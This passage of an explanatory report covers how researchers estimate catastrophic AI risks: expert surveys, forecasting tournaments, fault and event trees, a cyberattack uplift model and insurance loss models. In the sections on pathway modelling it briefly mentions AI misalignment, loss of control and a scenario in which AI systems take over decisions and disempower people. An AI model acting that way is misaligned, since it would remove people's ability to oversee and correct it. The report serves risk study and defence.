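| Society and environment | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
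| AI safety and failures | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions between AI agents |

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

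| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief local outage | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion |
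| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more |

The full scale has seven more columns, for property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Some of the catastrophic harms in these columns are intangible, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied in any column, so a harm could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

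### The highest-rated risks

Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so there is little reason to rank one above the other. The categories also overlap, because "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, and "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as hacking or deception whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

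Power centralization at 18.0%, competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing each other) at 16.6%, and false information at 12.8% came next among the five most severe risks. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues chose those five by average severity, on a scale from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. The five averages lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so they show little of the difference in the risks' chances of catastrophe. Averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, although each step up the financial scale multiplies the loss by about a hundred. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of negligible harm would average 1.8 and rank below a risk certain to cause only minor harm, which would average 2. The percentage chances of catastrophe are a better guide for anyone worried about the worst outcomes.

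With pragmatic mitigations, both leading risks fell to about 12%. Environmental harm was also at 12%, inequality and unemployment was at 11%, as was power centralization, and every other risk was between 5% and 10%. The researchers described these mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict new laws. They also did not ask which measures would work. The fall from 21% to 12% is therefore evidence that experts think the danger is partly avoidable, but it doesn't estimate the effect of any particular policy.

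The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models.

### What a 21% chance means here

The percentages are averages of opinion, and a few very worried people can raise an average a lot. If 80 experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and 20 gave it 85%, the average would be 21%. The real answers may not have been this uneven, but Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and more worried still about the risks they specialise in.

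The money threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. Setting them at $100 billion and one million deaths equates each death with $100,000, compared with $20 million per casualty in the Californian and New York laws. An accident that killed 900,000 people and did $9 billion of damage would be only "severe" on these two measures. GovAI's week-long blackout would count as catastrophic because of its cost, even though its death toll was roughly estimated at below 5,000.

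Some experts thought the world had already passed the financial threshold for catastrophe. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion a year. One participant still wrote that "Cyber attacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating". This participant put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and thought that attacks involving AI exceeded it on their own.

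American figures make this believable for cybercrime as a whole. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). At that rate, losses in the United States alone would reach about $105 billion in five years. It is much harder to estimate how much of that money criminals could not have stolen without AI. But if many experts reasoned as this participant did, part of the 21% reflects present losses continuing, which is a real problem but very different from a million deaths.

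The higher threshold also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level on the scale. The mildest blackout in the Lloyd's scenario, with direct losses of $60.9 billion, falls in that range.

The infrastructure column defines a catastrophe even more loosely. Its example is several countries without power. Someone who took that literally could have counted the Iberian blackout of 2025, which cut off power in two countries, although for less than a day for most people. The column's heading for this level, "continental to global infrastructure collapse", suggests that the researchers meant something far larger, but each expert had to decide how to interpret the level.

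The percentages also can't be added together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the survey, warns against combining them because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If all 18 described the same few disasters under different names, it could be as low as 10%. The researchers did not ask for this combined probability.

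News coverage can easily obscure these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", and mentions the $100 billion alternative only later. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would think experts had given a 20% chance of millions of deaths, but nobody had asked them to estimate that separately.

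### Severity and worry

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the risks that worried them most, up to three from the list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts. Next were power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities were both at 21.6%.

This order differs from the severity ranking in several places. Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of catastrophe but only tied for fourth as a worry. Disinformation and loss of a shared reality were among the top five worries but not among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a worry and twentieth by severity.

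One reason is that only participants who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, whereas everyone could choose any risk as one that worried them. Experts also worry about things the scale does not measure. One participant deliberately left out probable harms that governments and engineers seemed likely to fix, and chose harms that would be hard to reverse, including overreliance.

The experts didn't agree on the main worry either. If they had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% of the picks. The weapons and cyberattacks category received about twice that share, but almost three-quarters of the experts left it out.

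### Which sectors experts consider exposed

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Across the 24 risks, they gave the highest ratings to information (which includes telecommunications and data processing), national security and finance. The combined sector of agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing was among the lowest, with typical ratings of 2 or 3.

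The high rating for finance fits the evidence that banks and markets depend heavily on software, but we can't infer much from it about crashes or bank runs, because the experts were mainly thinking of fraud, security flaws and failures of AI systems. One expert also mentioned market manipulation.

The survey has no separate rating for power grids. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, lists utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport companies. These all share one rating, so readers can't tell whether experts considered power grids more exposed than shops.

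The low rating for manufacturing may also understate some risks. The survey defined vulnerability partly as how much a sector uses or depends on AI, and experts gave lower ratings to sectors that use little of it. But an attacker can use AI against a factory that doesn't use it. The ranking also combines all 24 risks, including many that hardly concern a chemical plant, such as toxic content and loss of privacy. A plant could rank low overall and still be very exposed to the one risk that could lead to a toxic cloud.

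### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probabilities of precisely defined events. They often include superforecasters, people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

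Saeri and colleagues report that estimates from such tournaments for AI alone range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi survey's 21% is 60 to 2,100 times higher. But the tournaments' threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is 800 times the survey's death threshold, and financial damage doesn't count towards it.

In a newer survey, the same people answered questions about a small catastrophe and a huge one, so their answers can be used to estimate how much the definition matters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

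Experts and superforecasters also said that if such an event did happen, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They gave a one-in-four chance by 2031, which appears to carry the same condition. If so, the experts' overall probability for 2031 is about 16% (62% × 25%). Otherwise, it is 25%.

| Who gave the estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, for weapons and cyberattacks | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | 21% |
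| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% of humanity dead | 2030 | 1% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is slow | 10% of humanity dead | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Earlier tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The Institute's experts gave estimates 16 to 200 times lower for the higher threshold than for the lower one. The difference in definition can therefore explain most of the gap between the Delphi survey and the tournaments, though probably not all.

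The Institute's lower threshold should be much easier to meet than the Delphi survey's, since it needs only 50 deaths and covers every kind of AI. Yet its experts gave it a probability similar to or lower than the one the Delphi experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone. Differences in method could explain this. The Delphi survey reported means, whereas the Institute reported medians, which a few very high answers barely affect. The Delphi experts could also count intangible harms and add up losses over five years, while the Institute asked about a single event.

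Some disagreement remains even when people answer exactly the same question. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. Both groups used the same definition of existential catastrophe. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause one by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

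The threshold also affects which risks seem most important. The Institute's forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as ways the smaller event might happen. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. In the Delphi survey, lack of robustness, the category closest to an infrastructure error, was not among the five most severe risks. This makes sense, because a faulty control system could quite easily kill 50 people but would be very unlikely to kill a million.

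All these estimates also go out of date quickly. The 2022 tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi experts finished five months before any model completed one of AISI's simulated company networks. The Institute's survey came after that first completion but before two models broke into the hardest network. Experts might well give higher estimates for cyberattacks today.

### Official lists

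The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most powerful models for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks. The four specified risks do not include financial markets or robots, and critical infrastructure appears in the code mainly as a target for hackers.

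The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here refers to effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs and reduced human autonomy, rather than to banking crises. Cyberattacks have their own section, but grids, finance and robots do not. The 2025 edition did include a section on the risk that many organisations in sectors such as finance would fail at the same time because they relied on the same few AI models.

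The UK's National Risk Register lists events for emergency planners. Its 2025 edition includes a failure of the national electricity transmission system, cyberattacks on several kinds of infrastructure, and technical failures at major banks. Its closest entry to robots is malicious use of drones. The government treats AI separately as a "chronic" risk, a long-term trend that can make many of these events more likely or more harmful. The register is the only one of the three with separate entries for grids and finance, but those entries are not about AI.

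### Ranking by capability or by sector

Lists of AI risks mostly sort them by what a model can do because developers can test that before release. They can measure whether a model is good at hacking, but they can't know whether a future user will attack a bank or a waterworks. One safeguard can also protect many sectors. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same model could help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so measures on the model itself could reduce several risks at once.

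This approach works poorly for harm that depends much more on where people install an AI system than on how capable it is. Baidu's taxis blocked roads in Wuhan because they stopped when they lost their connection, and no test of hacking or weapons knowledge would have predicted that. Trading models could each pass every test on the EU's list and still all sell the same shares. A list sorted by sector would draw attention to these cases and to the people who can prevent them, such as a grid operator or a financial regulator. But it could miss a weakness that many sectors share, because each regulator would see only its own part.

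Combining the two would be better, and the Delphi survey partly did this by rating the vulnerability of 14 sectors to 24 risks. But it asked about the probability of catastrophe only for each risk as a whole, not how likely AI was to cause a long blackout or a failure of the payment system. A grid operator would learn more from a forecast of one defined event, such as an AI-enabled attack that cuts power to 10 million people for a week. Such an attack would be close to the $10 billion level that GovAI suggests watching, and forecasters could later check whether they had been right.

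## How researchers model a pathway from cause to loss

A risk model sets out the steps from a first cause to a loss, such as an AI-enabled attack that cuts power to 10 million people. This lets forecasters consider each step instead of guessing one probability for the whole event. A flowchart of the steps needs almost no data, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. More ambitious models estimate this by putting a number on each step and combining the numbers, which requires data that hardly exist for AI.

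### Pathways in words

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a flowchart for each of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each chart runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Barriers can go anywhere along the chart. Developers can limit what the model can do, defenders can strengthen their networks, and operators can prepare to contain the damage.

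Chin also describes each risk on seven dimensions. Two of the risks show how they work.

| Dimension | What it asks | Cyber offence | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Varies |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems act? | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or many? | One | Many |
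| Linearity | Is it a simple chain, or are there feedback loops? | Simple chain | Feedback loops |
| Reach | Does the harm spread to outsiders? | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Order | Is the harm direct or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Varies |

The labels matter because Chin ties different safety measures to them. Traditional risk management is supposed to be enough for a simple chain, while feedback loops call for other methods. But the label for cyber offence, a simple chain with little harm to outsiders, is doubtful. It fits a theft from one company, but it fits NotPetya poorly, because NotPetya did much of its damage to companies it never infected. An analyst who accepted the label might leave those companies out. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and the paper's detailed discussion and summary table give gradual loss of control different labels for competency and order.

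Chin gives one scenario per risk and no probabilities. The charts help readers find places to put a barrier, but they can't show which barrier is worth the most money.

Sienicki and Sienicki concentrate on the barriers. Their general chain is much like the one in the first section, but they add that steps can overlap and a pathway can start partway through the chain. They use a separate chain for permanent disempowerment, in which AI systems take over important decisions, people's influence shrinks, and they lose the means to regain it.

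The researchers require separate evidence for each step. The Astra models' success on AISI's hardest simulated network is therefore strong evidence about the intrusion step, but almost none about whether a blackout would last a week. A safeguard that blocks an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway but may leave another one open.

In ordinary failure mode and effects analysis, engineers score each possible failure for how likely it is and how easily staff would detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such scores and no probability of extinction. They express the "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit. The gap can grow without becoming dangerous if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and it may already be too wide even if it stays constant. Leaving out the scores is honest,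 but it doesn't help a grid operator decide between a spare transformer and a better alarm.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have spent decades estimating the probabilities of chains like these. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. It joins them with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where any one is enough. If causes A and B are independent, their combined probability is P(A)P(B) under AND and P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) under OR. An event tree starts with the first failure and works forwards, branching at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails.

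This example uses one of the waterworks from the first section, with invented figures. The AI agent sends a dangerous pump setting twice a year. The low-pressure alarm fails 1% of the time, and so does the controller's fixed limit. Staff should notice the trouble even without the alarm, but they fail to take over 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the town loses its water 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years.

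Now suppose that the alarm and the limit share a sensor, which causes half of each one's failures. Each still fails 1% of the time, but they fail together about 0.5% of the time, and the town loses its water roughly once in 1,000 years. A tree that leaves out the shared sensor underestimates how often this happens by a factor of about 50.

Probabilistic risk assessment combines trees of possible failures with estimates of the damage at the end of each branch, to estimate how often accidents of different sizes will happen per year. It works best for parts like pumps and valves, because operators have long records of how often these fail. An AI agent has no comparable record, and its supplier may change its behaviour with an update next month. Attacks also aren't random, because attackers look for the weakest branch.

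AI can also cause an accident when no component has failed. An agent told to save electricity might follow its instructions by keeping the water tanks nearly empty, leaving too little water for a fire brigade. For systems with feedback loops, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation even if every part worked. This method can find problems that a fault tree would miss, but it does not produce a probability.

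Cybersecurity researchers usually model a pathway from cause to loss with an attack tree, which maps the routes an intruder could take through a network. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a coarser model instead because a tree for one typical network would not represent the variety of real ones, there is little data at that level of detail, and experts would have to estimate far too many probabilities.

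### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the organisation SaferAI, object that AI companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it passes some threshold, but don't measure the risk itself. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The team therefore estimates the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many imagined repetitions of the same year. For each of nine kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

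Their most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. For criminals without significant help from AI, they assume 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year.

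The researchers checked their estimate against other evidence. Their figures imply that each group of ten people collects about $2.1 million in ransoms, which is plausible for professional criminals. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, total ransoms would be around $600 million a year, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check doesn't confirm the individual steps, but it would have shown if the total were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

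### An invented example of uplift

Invented round numbers make it easier to see how AI affects such a calculation. Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year to cause a large blackout. Each attempt has a 30% chance of getting into the utility's network. Attempts that get in have a 10% chance of reaching the control system, and those that reach it have a 5% chance of defeating the protective equipment. That gives 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.075 blackouts a year, or about one every 13 years.

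If AI doubles the number of attempts and each of the three chances, there would be 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2 blackouts a year, 16 times as many as before. The chance of at least one blackout in a given year would rise from about 7% to 70%, provided the blackouts occur independently. An AI system that always got into the network but helped with nothing else would raise the number of blackouts only to 0.25 a year, which is the reason for the rule about evidence for a single step.

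Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one applies to attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose an analyst instead uses averages over all 50 attempts. Five attempts come from an expert team that succeeds at the three steps 90%, 90% and 50% of the time, and 45 come from amateurs who can never defeat the protective equipment. The averages can still be 30%, 10% and 5%, but the experts alone would cause 5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about two blackouts a year, which is 27 times the first answer.

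Separating experts from amateurs also changes the estimated effect of AI. AI can't double a chance of success that is already 90%. If it made the experts perfect at every step and doubled their attempts, they would cause 10 blackouts a year, five times as many as before. Helping the amateurs could be just as harmful. If they made 90 attempts, each with an overall chance of 10%, they would add nine blackouts. To estimate uplift, an analyst therefore needs to know which attackers are getting the help, which an average over all attackers doesn't show.

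Attempts can also affect one another. Later attacks are less likely to succeed if defenders repair the flaw after the first one, and more likely to if attackers share a method that works.

Murray and colleagues ask estimators for the probability that each step succeeds if the previous one did, which avoids the simplest form of this mistake. Estimators still have to remember that attackers who get that far are more capable than average.

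### Benchmarks and simulated experts

To estimate the effect of AI, the SaferAI team linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench is a collection of about 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses known flaws in real software. The team asked experts how likely each step would be to succeed if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

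The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took so much work that the researchers did it only for ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for anything implausible.

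A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's range at a time, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses. The table shows the most likely value for each step of the ransomware attack. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Step | Without AI | With AI as of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
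|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run harmful software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain wider permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Move to other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep a channel for commands | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With AI as of October 2025, the middle 90% of simulated losses ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of roughly 200. With AI that solves every task, they ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Human experts expected much larger increases from AI than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well about probabilities, and most of the gap came from quantities that have no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

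The model's link to the benchmarks is weak. In the BountyBench results the team used, an OpenAI system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To fit this into the model, the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The benchmarks also contain nothing about negotiating a ransom, but the team had to use one of them to estimate the ransom's size.

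Scores from AISI's cyber ranges would probably be better inputs for this part, because the ranges test whole intrusions, which are much closer to what criminals do than separate puzzles are. The scores would also be more recent, which matters because AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025.

### The two infrastructure scenarios

Two of the nine models cover attacks on electricity companies by teams as capable as the leading state hackers. In the small scenario, the attackers target a regional company with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands lose power for hours or days. In the large one, they target a company with 7 to 9 million customers across several states, and about a million lose power. GovAI considered a far larger blackout, lasting a week and affecting 100 million people.

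Expected losses rose with AI in both scenarios. For the large company, the simulated experts thought that AI as of October 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with the most sophisticated attack techniques, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. At that level, the number of groups attacking large companies grew relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks increased less against large companies because their better defences would still stop many of the attackers.

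These results deserve less weight than the ransomware estimates because they rest on simulated experts and very few past attacks. Some of the team's other results show how such estimates can go wrong. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could hinder skilled hackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The narrower ranges cut off some of the worst outcomes, which lowered the average even where AI had made no difference.

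Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence, which probably makes the risk look too high. They also assumed that AI would never refuse an attacker's request. They suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, a factor that would be easy to add but hard to estimate. The model has a deeper problem with attacks that nobody makes today. If no amateurs currently attack uranium plants, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero.

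### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already have to estimate losses from events without precedent. In one exercise, the US government asked them what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

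*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often it might happen and what it would cost. The organisers would add the result to a running total, publish it and commission another story. Keeping the groups apart matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to give it a probability close to zero. The stories should also include decisions that could have prevented the disaster, since these suggest barriers.

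The method is meant to fill a gap in ordinary risk analysis. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past losses in effect assigns the last two groups a cost of zero. Each new story moves one catastrophe into the imagined group, where people can at least debate its cost.

The formula for total loss comes from insurance. If *n* disasters happen in a period and cost *Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₙ, the total loss is *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ. Both the number of disasters and their costs are uncertain. In the simplest version, called a compound Poisson process, disasters arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and each costs μ on average, however many occur. The expected loss is then λμ a year. If the costs have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the yearly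 total is √(λ(μ² + σ²)).

Two risks with the same expected loss can differ greatly in how much their losses vary from year to year. A $100 billion disaster that happens on average once a century has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the same as an average of ten attacks a year that cost $100 million each. If the cost of each event is fixed, the standard deviation of annual losses is $10 billion for the disaster and about $0.3 billion for the attacks. A large company could treat the attacks as a running cost, but the disaster could bankrupt it in any year.

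### Heavy tails

Estimates of expected loss become unreliable when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Statisticians say such losses have a heavy tail. In one standard model, no disaster costs less than $1 billion, and the chance that one costs more than *z* billion dollars is 1/*z*^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The average disaster costs $3 billion if α is 1.5 and $11 billion if α is 1.1. The chance that a disaster costs more than $10 billion is about 3% in the first case and 8% in the second, so a few dozen past disasters might not be enough to tell the two apart. When α is 1.1, fewer than one disaster in 150 costs more than $100 billion, but those few account for 63% of the expected loss. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the expected loss is useless as a guide.

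Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but the curves they fit to experts' answers have a fixed maximum, so their simulation cannot produce a loss above it. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and telling decision-makers the chance that harm will exceed a given amount, which is more relevant to a catastrophe threshold than the average is.

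### Adding up linked disasters

A government concerned about several AI risks can add up their expected losses, whether or not the disasters are linked. Suppose a blackout and a failure of the payment system each have a 1% chance of happening this year and would each add $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion for each and $2 billion for both. This is true even if one always causes the other, because the link makes the losses more likely to fall in the same year without changing the average loss per year.

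The link does change the chance of a very bad year, as it did for the hundred power stations in the first section. In their basic model, Carpenter and colleagues add up the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of different risks, which is correct only if the risks are not linked. They accept that real disasters can cluster and cascade from one sector to another, and say the model could be changed to allow for this.

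Researchers who add losses together also need to check what each figure includes. A blackout and a payment failure that would each cost $100 billion alone might cost $300 billion together, because shoppers could neither pay by card nor withdraw cash. Teams that estimate each scenario separately will miss the extra $100 billion. They can also overstate the total if they both count losses from the same closed shops.

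In an Apollo Research playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) chart 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity. They divide the chart into "deviation", which falls short of a national emergency; "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, in which humanity dies out. Economic impact is a reasonable measure of a long electricity shortage, but it makes little sense for extinction, which would leave nobody to bear the cost. They also use arbitrary scales from 0 to 100 and give no probabilities, so the chart can help sort scenarios but can't be used to calculate an expected loss.

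### Whether the numbers are worth having

A critic could say that this arithmetic makes guesses seem more reliable than they are. A figure such as $102 million looks like a measurement, and readers tend to remember it after they have forgotten the range around it. The formulas can also hide the weakest assumption. Carpenter and colleagues calculate how far an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the risk, but they assume that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, adding more imagined disasters makes the total less accurate, and nobody can check whether they do until some of the disasters happen.

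The same argument arose over nuclear power. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, because it drew attention to small leaks and human error, both of which were central to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

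Murray and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but argue that publishing the figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Calling a risk "moderate" also involves assumptions about attackers, barriers and damage, but nobody else can inspect them.

In the invented blackout example, one expert might expect a blackout every 13 years and another every three. If they wrote out the steps, they might find that they disagreed only about the protective equipment, with the first giving attackers a 5% chance of getting past it and the second 20%. Engineers could then test that equipment. The test would probably do more to settle the dispute than another survey, though the final figure would still be imprecise.
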